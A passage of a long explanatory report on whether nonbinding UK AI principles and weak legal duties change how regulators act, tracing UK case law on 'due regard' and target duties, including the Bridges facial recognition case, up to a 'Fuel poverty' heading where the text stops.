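# Whether nonbinding oversight principles change how regulators treat frontier AI

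## What nonbinding principles and weak duties ask of regulators

Governments often want regulators to consider something without ordering them to take any particular action. They can publish a nonbinding principle, a statement of how regulators should act that no law obliges them to follow. They can also pass a weak legal duty, which binds regulators but demands little. For example, a regulator might have to consider economic growth before each decision but remain free to decide against it. Whether such principles or duties change what regulators do is an old question in Britain, where weak duties cover subjects from wildlife to equality. It matters for artificial intelligence because in 2023 the UK government chose to regulate AI through nonbinding principles, with no separate rules for the most capable systems.

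### What a regulator can do

A regulator is a public body that supervises an industry or activity. In the UK, an Act of Parliament usually sets out whom a regulator supervises (its remit) and what it may do to them. For instance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. It can demand information from organisations that handle personal data and fine them if they break the rules.

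A regulator that gets its powers from a statute can do only what the statute allows, expressly or by implication. If it exceeds its remit by fining a company, the company can ask for judicial review, a court case that tests whether a public body acted lawfully, and the court can cancel the fine. The regulator can't defend the fine by showing that it meant well or that a minister encouraged it. Ministers can give binding directions to some regulators, but only where an Act lets them. UK Finance (2023), the banks' trade body, said of the government's AI plans that neither the government nor a central AI unit could direct or override regulators without a new statute.

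A harm can be obvious and still fall outside every regulator's powers. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper (a formal statement of policy) that introduced the AI principles, gives an example from legal services. Regulators in that sector oversee only six specific kinds of legal work, and an AI system could write wills or contracts without coming under any of the six. Self-driving cars raised the same problem, because the law had kept people safe on the roads by licensing human drivers. Closing gaps like these requires a change in the law, however keen the regulator is.

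### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. "General-purpose" is the important part for regulation, since one model may write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. The official definition compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, so the models that count as frontier change over time. One example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a select group of partners. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out, and so lie beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach.

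At least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none of them exists to regulate AI. A medical regulator deals with a frontier model when someone builds it into a medical device, and a financial regulator does so when a bank uses it. None of these regulators has as its main job the safety of the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, but it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and has no regulatory powers.

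### The five AI principles

In the white paper, the UK government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI within their remits:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** The relevant people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses an AI system, and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
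- **Fairness.** AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

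These principles build on ones that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had already adopted. They are broad enough to conflict with one another. The white paper's example is that it may be hard to check whether an algorithm treats people fairly without sensitive personal data about them. The government left regulators to use their own judgement to settle such conflicts. The framework also included a principle on redress but created no new rights and no new routes for complaint.

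Ministers chose this light approach deliberately, arguing that rigid new legislation could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. *UK explains how it will regulate AI* (2023), an early reading by the law firm Freshfields, said the government wanted regulators to consider lighter tools such as guidance and to focus first on high-risk uses.

The UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (February 2024) calls the white paper's principles "voluntary" and leaves their use "ultimately at regulators' discretion". Much of its advice lists things regulators "could" do, such as publishing an AI plan or citing a technical standard. The principles do not override existing law, and some may be irrelevant to some regulators. The guidance also concedes that a regulator can hold an AI developer legally to account only if it already regulates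 that developer.

### The proposed duty, and what became of it

The white paper proposed an initial period without legislation, after which the government expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have due regard to the five principles "when parliamentary time allows". A duty to have regard requires a body to consider a stated matter when it makes a decision, but not to give it priority. The equality duty on British public bodies also uses the phrase "due regard", which courts have read as requiring consideration in proportion to what is at stake.

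Under the proposal, a regulator would have had to show that it had taken account of the principles, but it could still have concluded that its sector needed no action on one of them. The UK government presented this freedom as a strength of the plan. It also planned not to introduce the duty if monitoring suggested that the voluntary approach worked well enough.

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a consultation that drew 409 written submissions, reported that most of those who answered the question agreed that a duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Nearly a quarter added that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. Around a third wanted further targeted legislation, and many of them suggested wider powers because some regulators' existing remits would limit what they could do with the principles. Others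 feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and innovation. The government decided it would "not rush to legislate" and would keep the matter under review.

Parliament never enacted the duty. According to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, the new government that took office in July 2024 kept its predecessor's approach. In its first King's Speech, the annual statement of planned laws, it promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, a different and much stronger measure than a duty on regulators. That legislation had not appeared either when the House of Lords debated AI on 4 June 2026. In that debate, Lord Harper, a member of the government that wrote the white paper, was still asking for a short law that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt the principles, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

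Other attempts to legislate have also produced no law so far. In March 2025 a private member's bill (one from an individual member of Parliament, without government backing) proposed a new AI authority, but it did not get past its first reading, according to the law firm RPC's *UK AI regulation*. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator. The government's deadline to reply passed without any commitment, according to the campaign group Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation,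 Science and Trade Committee wrote that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

### Kinds of legal duty

How much the duty would have added depends on where a duty to have regard stands among the requirements Parliament can place on a public body, which vary widely. In *A New Sort of Duty?*, the environmental lawyer Colin Reid (2012) sorted statutory duties into rough, sometimes overlapping groups. His examples come mostly from environmental law, particularly Scottish climate legislation.

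| Kind of duty | What the body must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Carry out a specific task | Local authorities must inspect their areas for contaminated land |
| Procedural | Follow set steps in carrying out a task | Scottish ministers must consult before they publish a land use strategy |
| Relationship | Consult, report to or obey another authority | The Environment Agency must follow ministers' directions |
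| Have regard | Consider a stated matter, without having to give it overriding weight | Scottish ministers must have regard to certain criteria when they set annual emissions targets |
| Purposive | Pursue a general objective in its work | Ministers and public bodies must use their climate functions in a way that encourages equal opportunities |
| Endeavour, or target | Work towards a broadly defined aim, often only as far as is practicable | Scottish ministers must ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that government buildings perform well on energy |
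| Outcome | Make sure that a stated result comes about | The Secretary of State must ensure that the UK's net carbon account for 2050 is at least 80% below its 1990 level (the figure when Reid wrote) |

Judges had called endeavour duties "target duties", and that name remains common. It means a broad duty owed to the public at large to work towards a goal, and individuals usually cannot enforce it. Reid preferred "endeavour" because some statutes set targets that a body must hit, and the older name makes the two kinds of duty easy to confuse.

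The new kind of duty in Reid's article was the outcome duty, which makes a minister responsible for a result such as a country's emissions, even though no minister controls what millions of people and firms do over decades. Strong wording does not guarantee that a court will enforce the duty. Courts are more comfortable with a narrow operational duty, such as a council's duty to inspect land, because they can check whether the council did it.

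Have-regard, purposive and target duties count as weak. The proposed AI duty would have been a have-regard duty. The current AI principles don't fit anywhere in the table, because every duty in it comes from an Act of Parliament and the principles don't.

The gap between a nonbinding principle and even the weakest duty shows most clearly when a regulator does nothing. If a regulator under a have regard duty never thinks about the matter, it has broken the law and a court can set its decision aside. If it never thinks about the AI principles, it has disappointed a minister. (Policies without a statute behind them can still matter in court in some circumstances, but a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the law.)

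A second difference is that a duty to consider the principles would have given regulators a legal basis for doing so. Some regulators told the UK government they worried that they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles. A regulator that lets a consideration from outside its statute influence a decision may be inviting a legal challenge, so a nonbinding principle can be too weak to help even a regulator that wants to follow it.

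A duty to have regard would have required regulators to consider safety, security and robustness, but it would not have extended their remits or given them new powers. A frontier developer outside every regulator's remit would have stayed outside. This is presumably why so many respondents asked for new powers alongside the duty.

### Four levels of change

A principle or duty can "change" a regulator at four levels: what it records, how it decides, what it decides, and what effects its decisions have. People who disagree about weak duties are often talking about different levels.

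A hypothetical regulator, the Tutoring Standards Office, licenses companies that teach children online. The government publishes a principle that AI systems should be safe. Soon afterwards a company applies for permission to use an AI tutor built on a frontier model.

The Office changes its records by adding a box headed "AI safety" to its assessment form and a page on the principle to its annual report. It changes how it decides, with officers asking the company for test results before they make up their minds and bringing in someone who can interpret them. It changes what it decides by granting the licence on condition that a human tutor reviews any conversation in which a child seems distressed, which it would not have required before. Results change as well, with fewer children coming to harm.

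Each of these can happen without the next. The officers might fill in the new box with a stock sentence after they have already settled the matter. This is tick-box compliance, which means completing the paperwork a duty calls for without letting it affect the decision. The form would look much the same to an outsider if they had considered the question first. Or the officers might study the test results for a week and then grant the same licence they would have granted anyway. A duty to have regard permits this, and the white paper predicted that some regulators would look at a principle and find that they had nothing to do. Counting only changed decisions would miss the officers' extra thought in this second case. Completed forms are not a reliable measure either, because the thought they seem to record may never have taken place.

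The last step is the least certain because it depends on people the Office does not control. Even if the decision changes, children may be no safer. The company may accept the condition but assign so few staff to the reviews that nobody reads the conversations. Children may also stop using the licensed tutor and ask a general chatbot instead, whose developer the Office has no power over.

Evidence also gets harder to collect from one level to the next. Anyone can count annual reports that mention a principle. To learn how officials decide, a researcher has to interview them or read internal papers. Showing that a decision changed requires an estimate of what the regulator would otherwise have done, and showing that a result changed requires data on harm and a way to trace the harm to one licence condition. Most published evidence is therefore probably about records, and even a large amount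 of it would show little about how officials decide, what they decide or whether harm changes.

At every level, a change that follows a principle and matches it may have another cause. This is especially likely with the AI principles because they overlap so much with existing law. The white paper lists equality, data protection, consumer and competition laws that already require some form of fairness. Data protection law, for example, would lead the ICO to publish guidance on fairness in AI even without the principles.

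Timing can rule out some claims of influence. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency began its programme on software and AI in medical devices in 2021, two years before the white paper. In its 2024 response, the UK government described that agency and the ICO as continuing existing plans that aligned with the principles. That description is fair, but the plans could have aligned with the principles even if the principles had no effect on either body. Influence may even have run the other way, since the government consulted regulators while drafting the principles.

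When the change does come after the principle, the timing is less conclusive. Suppose that in the month before the Tutoring Standards Office imposed its condition, a newspaper reported that an AI tutor had given a child dangerous advice. The principle and the story both came before the condition, so either could explain it. If a similar office in a country with no such principle imposed the same condition after reading the same story, the story looks like the better explanation. Even then, the principle may have contributed, for instance by giving a junior officer language that helped win an argument the story had started, but someone would have to ask the officer to find out.

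## What courts require of bodies that must have regard to something

Finding out whether a principle influenced an official usually means asking that official, and judicial review comes close to doing so. A public body whose decision is challenged must explain how it reached that decision, normally by producing witness statements and the papers that officials gave to the decision-maker. Judgments therefore describe in unusual detail how bodies reach decisions. But they are a poor guide to how bodies behave in general, because a decision reaches a judge only if someone objects to it and can afford to challenge it.

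### What a judge asks

*The Public Sector Equality Duty* (Sales, 2010), a lecture by a then High Court judge, places duties of this kind within ordinary administrative law. A public body must consider some matters, must ignore others, and may decide for itself whether to consider the rest. If it has a duty to have regard to something, it must consider it, whereas the AI principles are at most optional considerations.

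The judge checks whether the body considered the matter before it decided, whether the person with the power to decide did the considering, and whether that person knew enough about the likely effects to consider them properly. The judge does not assess whether the decision was a good one.

The body decides how much weight to give the matter. In *Hurley and Moore*, a 2012 case about raising university fees to £9,000, Lord Justice Elias reasoned that if judges could overturn a decision because they would have given equality more weight, unelected judges would be reviewing the merits of almost everything public bodies decide. The High Court quoted this passage in *R (Rights Community Action Ltd) v Secretary of State for Levelling Up* (2024). Courts can still intervene if the weighing is so unreasonable that it is legally irrational, as a case summary by the Equality Commission for Northern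 Ireland notes, but this is rarely easy to prove.

Suppose Parliament had required the Tutoring Standards Office, the imaginary regulator that licensed an AI tutor, to have due regard to AI safety. If its officers studied alarming test results and still licensed the tutor, a judge who thought the decision foolish would have to let the licence stand, unless no sensible regulator could have granted it.

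Judges look harder when the stakes are higher. Sales expected courts to match the effort they demanded to the importance of the decision and to how much warning the body had of a harmful effect. He wondered whether the duty would reach decisions as small as spending on paper clips. In *Hotak*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court accepted that it could not define the duty much more precisely, because what the duty demands varies so much with the facts. That is sensible, but it means that a body can't know in advance how much consideration is enough. Sales worried that authorities would protect themselves with over-elaborate procedures that slowed their decisions.

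### How the equality duty acquired force

Most of the case law concerns the public sector equality duty. Since April 2011, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 has required public authorities to have due regard, in all their functions, to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty covers race, sex, disability, age and several other characteristics. It replaced separate duties on race, disability and sex, and several of the leading cases arose under those earlier duties.

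The race duty is the oldest, and for decades it had very little effect. *Litigating the Public Sector Equality Duty* (McColgan, 2015), a history by a barrister and law professor, traces it to a section of the Race Relations Act 1976 that contained the words "due regard" but applied only to local authorities. McColgan found no case in which that section had supported a judicial review of a public authority. Parliament rewrote the duty in 2000, after an official inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, had found institutional racism in the police. The new version covered many more bodies, but it led to no litigation at first. In 2006 an investigation by the Commission for Racial Equality found that only 42.4% of councils had, in the previous four years, assessed how any of their policies might affect racial equality.

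The Ministry of Defence had set up a compensation scheme for former prisoners of the Japanese that excluded British subjects unless they, a parent or a grandparent had been born in the UK. In July 2005 Elias, then a High Court judge, held that the ministry had broken the race duty because it had not considered beforehand whether such an obviously discriminatory rule was justified. The Court of Appeal agreed the following year that public bodies had to think about discrimination before they made policy. In McColgan's view, these rulings turned a nearly useless provision into a valuable tool for public lawyers.

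In 2007 Harrow council in London decided to restrict adult care to people with "critical" needs. Its officials had written an equality assessment and had seen that disabled people might suffer, but the papers for councillors referred only obliquely to disability law. The judge found that a busy councillor would not learn the council's duties from this reference, and that a good record on disability did not make up for it. In the *Baker* case of 2008, by contrast, a planning inspector did not mention the race duty when she refused Irish Travellers permission to build on protected land. The Court of Appeal held that she had complied in substance because she had weighed the disadvantages that Travellers face.

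These two cases show that a court should judge a body on whether it honestly considered the matter, not on whether it completed the formalities. The judge has to work that out from whatever documents survive.

### Brown and Bracking

In 2008 a retired, disabled woman without a car challenged the closure of her rural post office. She lost, but the judgment in *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* set out six points that courts have used ever since:

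1. The decision-maker must know about the duty.
2. Consideration must come before the decision and at the time of making it. A justification that the body thinks up afterwards does not count.
3. The body must consider the matter in substance, with rigour and with an open mind, and not as an exercise in ticking boxes.
4. The body cannot delegate the duty. Staff or contractors can do the practical work, but only under proper supervision.
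5. The duty continues, so a body may have to think again as it learns more.
6. Keeping a record of the consideration is good practice.

In *Bracking*, in November 2013, the Court of Appeal added to these and applied them to a minister. The Minister for Disabled People had decided to close the Independent Living Fund, which gave disabled people money on top of the care their councils provided. Several users sued, lost in the High Court and appealed.

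Lord Justice McCombe collected the principles from earlier cases into a list that judges still quote. A minister must consider the matter personally, and a court will not assume that she knew whatever her officials knew. Officials must be rigorous in gathering and reporting information, and must not just tell her what she wants to hear. She must assess how bad the harm might be, and how to avoid it, before adopting the policy. She must also consider the specific needs listed in the Act, not just show general goodwill towards equality. If the information isn't available, the body may have to get it, often by consulting the people affected.

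The minister failed on two of these points, according to a Garden Court Chambers bulletin (2013). Her papers did not fully summarise the consultation responses that described the harm closure would do. There was also too little evidence that she had focused on the statutory questions and on what might happen to the fund's users. The court did not need to find that she was indifferent to them. Under *Brown*, keeping records is good practice rather than a legal duty, but a minister who cannot show what she considered may lose even if she considered it.

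Ministers can win these cases. Early in 2014 the same court upheld the "bedroom tax", a cut in housing benefit for tenants with spare rooms, although it plainly threatened disabled people who needed a room of their own. The policy survived because the Secretary of State had known about this harm when he chose it. The Legal Action Group's summary of *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* records that he had considered the risks alongside the budget, knew his legal duties and had met them in substance.

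### Facial recognition in South Wales

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) applied the same requirements to an AI system. South Wales Police had been trialling live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of people of interest to the police. Cameras on vans or poles filmed everyone in range. NEC's NeoFace Watch software turned each face into a set of measurements and scored its similarity to the faces on the list. If a score exceeded a chosen threshold, the software raised an alert, and an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues should approach the person.

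The force used the system on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Hardly any belonged to suspects. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the cameras had captured his face twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty.

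He argued that the police had never found out whether the software discriminated, although scientific evidence suggested that such programs could misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others. He did not allege that it did discriminate. The force's only equality assessment, written in April 2017, was headed "Initial Assessment". The High Court thought this sufficient because nobody had produced firm evidence that this particular program was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Parliament had imposed the duty so that public bodies would not overlook things they ought to know, so the force could not wait for someone else to prove a problem.

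The first of the police's three defences was that an officer checked each alert. The judges answered that people also misidentify faces, and that in any case a check at the end of the process did not show that the force had informed itself about bias in the software.

They also relied on figures from a police constable, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He reported that 98.5% of the false alerts involved people classed as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias. The trouble is that he knew only who had triggered an alert. The system immediately deleted the data of everyone else, so he could not know how many people of each ethnicity had walked past. About three of the false alerts must have involved people from other groups. If 100,000 such people had passed the cameras, three mistakes would be very few. If only 300 had passed, the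 system would have wrongly flagged one in every hundred of them, probably many times the rate for white people. (His figures for sex were less reassuring on their face: 82% of alerts for women were false, against 66% for men. Two women on the watchlist with unusually generic faces accounted for a number of these.)

The police's last defence was a statement from their supplier, NEC. An NEC manager said the company had trained the program on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist giving evidence for Bridges, said nobody could rule out bias on that basis. The court did not try to decide between them. It accepted that the company's secrecy might be understandable, but held that a public body could not rely on it to discharge its own duty. It also noted that the police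 had obtained the statement to answer the lawsuit, not to inform themselves. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The fact that this was a trial of the software was no excuse, since a body ought to gather such information during a trial.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, interpreted the case as settling that the government, rather than the person affected, has to test a government algorithm. This matters a great deal in practice because Bridges could not have tested NeoFace Watch himself. But the duty bound only the police. NEC did not have to reveal anything, and the ruling would not oblige a frontier AI developer to open its models to a public body that wanted to use them. If the developer refused, the body would have to find another way to check the product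 or do without it, which gives a large customer some bargaining power.

The Court of Appeal declared that the force's use of the system had breached the right to private life, that its data protection assessment was defective, and that it had not complied with the equality duty. The use breached the right to private life because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The court did not ban the technology or order any test, and each side paid its own costs.

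### The tests that followed

Liberty wanted a ban on facial recognition. The Law Gazette reported that South Wales Police said the judgment pointed to a limited number of policy areas needing attention. In August 2021, a year after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police in London won Home Office funding to test the technology for accuracy and for differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute, signed a contract at the end of 2021 to do the testing for both forces.

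The laboratory's results came out in April 2023. It found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups when the police ran the software at certain settings, as Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition* reported. A lower threshold produces more alerts, including more false ones, and the Metropolitan Police had used a lower one, 0.55, in its ten trials between 2016 and 2019, according to National Technology News' *Police live facial recognition*. The finding therefore could not be assumed to hold for those trials. The laboratory had also avoided the argument about NEC's secrecy, since it could measure the program's errors without seeing the faces NEC had trained it on.

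Both forces said the study gave them the confidence to resume using facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. Civil liberties groups maintained that the police would still use it in a discriminatory way. Testing the software alone cannot settle that, because officers choose the watchlists and the places. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested Corsight's live system, a rival to NEC's, for a national police body, using the test images it collected in 2022.

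*Bridges* is probably the best example of a duty to have regard changing how public bodies handle an AI system. Testing gave the police evidence about bias that they had lacked throughout their trial of the system, and showed them which settings to avoid. It is harder to say how much of this the equality duty caused. The tests measured exactly what the judges had said the force should have checked, and a force that had not been in the case took part, which fits the court's stated hope that all police forces would make such checks. But the police had also lost on privacy, and years of public criticism over racial bias might have led them to run tests anyway. The police did not permanently stop using live facial recognition.

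### Weaker duties towards nature

Claimants who have relied on environmental duties have done worse. The Natural Environment and Rural Communities Act 2006 told public authorities to have regard to conserving biodiversity, but only so far as this was consistent with the proper exercise of their functions. In 2008 the conservation charity Buglife challenged a plan in the High Court to build a warehouse on West Thurrock Marshes in Essex, a former power station site with many rare invertebrates. The judge called the biodiversity duty weak and rejected the claim, and an appeal failed the next year. Later reviews examined whether the duty did any good outside court.

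The Environment Act 2021 created a seemingly stronger duty, requiring ministers to have "due regard", when making policy, to an official statement explaining five environmental principles, such as preventing damage and making polluters pay. This is close to the duty the government proposed for AI. The first case on it shows how little a claimant can gain from such a duty.

In December 2023 the housing department published a statement discouraging councils from setting energy standards for new homes above the national ones. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Rights: Community: Action Limited)* (2025) describes how ministers approved it. On 5 October officials sent a draft to the minister, Lee Rowley, with a short assessment against the environmental principles. The assessment was voluntary, because the duty to have regard to the principles did not take effect until 1 November. Rowley approved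 the draft. Responsibility then passed to another minister, Baroness Penn, who received a slightly revised version. By then the duty was in force, but nobody told her about it or gave her an assessment, and she approved publication. When a campaign group threatened to sue, officials wrote a longer assessment, dated February 2024. Penn and then Rowley looked at it and kept the policy.

The High Court dismissed the group's claim in July 2024. Mrs Justice Lieven agreed that ministers had to consider the principles with substance, rigour and an open mind, but she declined to apply the rest of the equality case law. She reasoned that environmental effects are more complex than a policy's effects on disabled people, for example, which are often fairly easy to set out. A stricter local standard might even do harm if it led builders to put up fewer efficient homes. She also thought that a conscientious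 assessment after the event could satisfy the duty.

The Court of Appeal corrected her on that last point in July 2025, holding that Penn had broken the law in December 2023 and that nothing written later could undo the breach. The Office for Environmental Protection, the watchdog for environmental law, had intervened to argue this and drew attention to the finding the same day. The campaigners still lost, because the judges found the February assessment adequate and made in good faith, and refused any relief, including a declaration. They noted that it reached much the same conclusions as the voluntary assessment from October. They also left open how far the equality cases apply to the environmental duty. In November 2025 the UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal because it saw no arguable point of law.

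The new duty produced two assessments and no change to the policy. The first suggests that a duty can change what officials write down even before it is binding. But the process broke down when the minister changed, within weeks of the duty taking effect.

### What a winning claimant gets

A court that finds a breach can quash (cancel) the decision, and the body must then decide again if it still wants the policy. The court can instead declare that the body broke the law and leave the decision in place, or it can grant neither remedy, as happened in the campaigners' case.

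McColgan's account contains examples of the first two. In 2008 the Court of Appeal quashed changes to the rules for secure training centres, which held children in custody, because the government had not analysed their effect on different racial groups. A year earlier a judge had found that the Home Office broke the race duty when it changed the rules for overseas doctors training in the UK, but he left the changes standing because the department had since done an assessment. When part of that case reached the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Sedley remarked that the department was fortunate its late assessment had not forced it to start again. The students in the 2012 fees case won only a declaration.

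After a court quashes a decision, the body may make the same decision again. After *Bracking* the government reconsidered the Independent Living Fund, and in March 2014 it again decided to close the fund. Two severely disabled users sued, arguing that the new minister still lacked adequate information about the effects. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected the claim. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Claimants lose challenge to retaken decision to shut Independent Living Fund*, she found that he knew closure would substantially affect many users' ability to live independently, and that he did not need to know exactly how many. The fund closed in 2015, the year the government had originally chosen.

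The Independent Living Fund's users had forced a minister to face what he was doing, and he did it anyway. The judges in *Bridges* defended such duties on the grounds that good process tends to produce better-informed and so better decisions, and that it makes public bodies accountable whatever they decide. The Independent Living Fund case supports the second claim, because the minister could no longer say that he hadn't known. The first claim is about what usually happens, and the judges gave no evidence for it. A handful of famous cases can't provide that evidence, because the decisions that bodies improve to avoid being sued never reach court.

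Since 2015, judges in England and Wales have also had to refuse relief if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same had the body acted lawfully, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. This is a problem for claimants who rely on a duty to have regard. Their complaint is always that the body didn't consider something properly, and the body can often reply that it would have made the same decision if it had.

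### Whether "due" makes a difference

Lawyers sometimes treat "due regard" as a stronger duty than plain "regard", with some justification. In *Baker*, the Court of Appeal defined due regard as the regard that is appropriate in all the circumstances, which gives a judge reason to demand more when a decision could do serious harm. In *Hotak*, Lord Neuberger also attributed the equality duty's flexible weight to the word "due".

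The history doesn't suggest that the word "due" alone adds much to a duty to have regard. The race duty included the word from 1976, when the duty was of almost no use to anyone suing a public authority, and still included it when the court in Elias gave the duty force in 2005. The Environment Act also uses the word, but the Court of Appeal left ministers to judge how much further to enquire, subject only to the irrationality test that judges apply to most public decisions anyway. The biodiversity duty lacked the word and was weak, but it also let authorities put their other functions first, so the missing "due" may not be the reason. A fair test would need two duties that differed only in that word, and these cases don't provide them.

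The subject of the equality duty better explains its strength. The *Bridges* judges dwelt on the Stephen Lawrence inquiry and the continuing distrust between the police and ethnic minorities, and they interpreted the duty with both in mind. The Equality Act also gives judges fairly specific questions to ask about identifiable groups.

The AI duty proposed in 2023 would have required "due regard" to five principles, but these were broad and could conflict, as the environmental principles can. Judges would probably have asked whether a regulator had considered them seriously and with an open mind, and let the regulator decide how much to investigate. Under the reasoning in the environmental case, even if a regulator had forgotten the principles, its decision might have stood if it wrote an honest assessment before the hearing.

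## How courts treat target duties and policies with no legal force

A target duty requires a public body to work towards a result, but in court it has often helped claimants less than a duty to have regard, which only requires the body to consider something. Claimants who rely on a duty to have regard can challenge whether the minister saw the right papers, and they sometimes win. Claimants who have sued over missed targets have mostly lost, because judges decided that the body only had to try to meet them.

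### Children without school places

The name "target duty" comes from *R v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Ali* (1990). The Education Act 1944 required the authority to secure "sufficient schools" for its area, but between 400 and 500 children in part of East London had no school place. The number of school-age children there had risen sharply, and the authority had only recently started building schools. The High Court judge Chamberlain (2023) pointed out in *AA + ORS v NHS Commissioning Board* that the authority had obviously not provided sufficient schools, whatever "sufficient" meant.

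Lord Justice Woolf nevertheless held that the authority was not necessarily in breach. He thought Parliament had meant the duty to benefit the community in general and had built a "degree of elasticity" into it. If an authority temporarily fell short through no fault of its own, the court would ask only whether it was taking the steps the Act required to correct the shortfall.

Even if the authority had breached its duty, the claimant would not have obtained an order. The education secretary could direct the authority to act but had declined, believing that it was already taking reasonable steps, and Woolf thought a minister was usually better placed than a court to judge whether intervention would help. Ordering the authority to obey the Act would have added nothing to the Act, and a declaration would have been equally pointless because the authority accepted that it had the duty. The only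 remaining use for the case was to find out whether the authority was to blame for the shortage. Woolf called that an inquest, which was not the purpose of judicial review, so the families got neither school places nor a finding on fault.

Courts treat duties owed to a particular person differently. In 1998 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, decided a case about a sick child in East Sussex whose council had cut the child's hours of home tuition, partly because it was short of money. The statute said that councils "shall make arrangements" for the suitable education of children who could not otherwise receive it, according to the copy of the judgment published by the human rights network ESCR-Net (1998). Legal Action Group's *In re T (A Minor)* records that the cut was unlawful because the council owed the duty to each such child and its lack of resources was irrelevant.

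### The 18-week standard

NHS England, which arranges specialist health services, also has a duty to "make arrangements", but the courts treated that duty very differently. Under 2012 regulations, it "must make arrangements to ensure" that at least 92% of patients have been waiting less than 18 weeks to start treatment (McCann, 2023, *Court of Appeal Upholds the High Court's Decision That Long Waiting Times*). Four transgender patients, a charity and the campaigning company Good Law Project sued over waits for gender identity services. One of the patients had been waiting over four years for a first appointment. In August 2022, 26,234 adults were waiting for a first appointment, 90% of them for more than 18 weeks.

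The claimants argued that a standard as precise as 92% of patients waiting less than 18 weeks could not be a mere target. Anyone can check whether that standard has been met, which is not true of "sufficient schools". Chamberlain responded by distinguishing three features of target duties that earlier judges had treated as one. The wording may be so broad that the body must decide for itself what standard to meet. The duty may require the body to act with a view to a result without requiring it to achieve that result. Or the body may owe the duty to the population as a whole and not to any individual. The waiting-time duty was precise, but Chamberlain held that the other two features made it a target duty.

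The 92% standard applied to all of NHS England's patients taken together, so NHS England could have met it without treating a single gender identity patient within 18 weeks. An order to meet it might therefore have done nothing for the people suing. Such an order would also have pushed NHS England to take money from other patients' care, and the judge had no way to tell whether that would do more good than harm. He worried that even a declaration would have this effect, since public bodies generally act on declarations. Partly because of these concerns, he held that the duty was only to make arrangements with a view to meeting the standard.

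Chamberlain accepted that NHS England might have been too slow to respond to rising demand but, as in *Ali*, the court considered only what the public body was doing at the time of the case. NHS England was putting money into the services, redesigning them and training specialists, so it was not in breach. The regulations did give individual patients a right to seek an offer of treatment elsewhere, but no other provider had a contract to treat these patients. The claimants also relied on a duty to have regard to the NHS Constitution, which refers to the 18-week standard. That argument failed too, because NHS England knew it was missing the standard and was trying to improve.

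The Court of Appeal agreed in July 2023, for partly different reasons. Earlier courts had read the phrase "make arrangements to ensure" both ways (Laird, 2023), so Lord Justice Popplewell looked at what NHS England could control. It does not treat patients itself, and strikes, staff shortages or a surge in demand could defeat even the best arrangements. He concluded that the minister who made the regulations could not have meant to impose a duty that NHS England might break through no fault of its own, according to the law report *Rex (AA and others) v National Health Service Commissioning Board* (ICLR, 2023). The court also confined the duty to treatment led by a consultant, which excluded the existing children's service.

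Popplewell's reasoning would apply to most regulators, since they too depend on what other organisations do. If Parliament told a regulator to "make arrangements to ensure" that AI developers kept their systems secure, a court would probably call that a target duty, however precisely the Act defined "secure".

### Fuel poverty

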